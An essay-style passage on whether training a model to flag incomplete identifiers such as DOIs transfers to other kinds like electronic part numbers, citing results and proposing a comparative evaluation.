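DOIs would be the easiest material to train on, because there are many of them and anyone can search the registry for free. But a model trained on them might learn only patterns specific to DOIs, instead of how to recognize incomplete references in general. For example, it might learn that "10.1038/nature" followed by only four digits is suspicious. That wouldn't help it recognize that the part number "ATmega328P" looks complete but matches a dozen order codes.

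The AskToAct results are mildly encouraging. Training raised the share of missing values that the model recovered by 9 points on unfamiliar tools, nearly as much as the 10 points on familiar ones. The other gains shrank more. The success rate of the model's questions rose by 50 points on familiar tools but 28 on unfamiliar ones, so the model had learned to ask in general but was worse at choosing what to ask. The unfamiliar tools also still had schemas that listed their arguments, whereas a part number has no schema to show that a package code should follow.

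Chen and colleagues' work on internal signals is evidence to the contrary. Their detectors for a wrong title or year were nearly useless on other fields of the same reference. If a model has no general internal signal that it is guessing, training it to flag guessed DOIs may not help it flag guesses about voltage regulators.

A procedure should transfer between types of reference more easily than a feeling of doubt. For example, the assistant can search for everything that begins with the given text, count the results, and complete the text only if there is one result. This works equally well in a DOI registry and a distributor's catalogue, provided the assistant has access to both. The procedure would need some adjustment for parts, because a missing suffix sometimes doesn't matter. A programmer asking about the ATmega328P's memory doesn't need the package code, so marking it as missing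 would be unnecessary.

To measure whether the habit of marking unresolved identifiers transfers from one kind to another, developers could train one copy of a model on DOIs and court citations and another on part numbers. They could then test both, along with the untrained model, on parts from a manufacturer that appeared in neither training set. If the first copy did about as well as the second, the habit would have carried over. The test should include complete identifiers that look cut off, such as ISO 860, because a model trained on thousands of truncated strings may start to mark complete ones as truncated.
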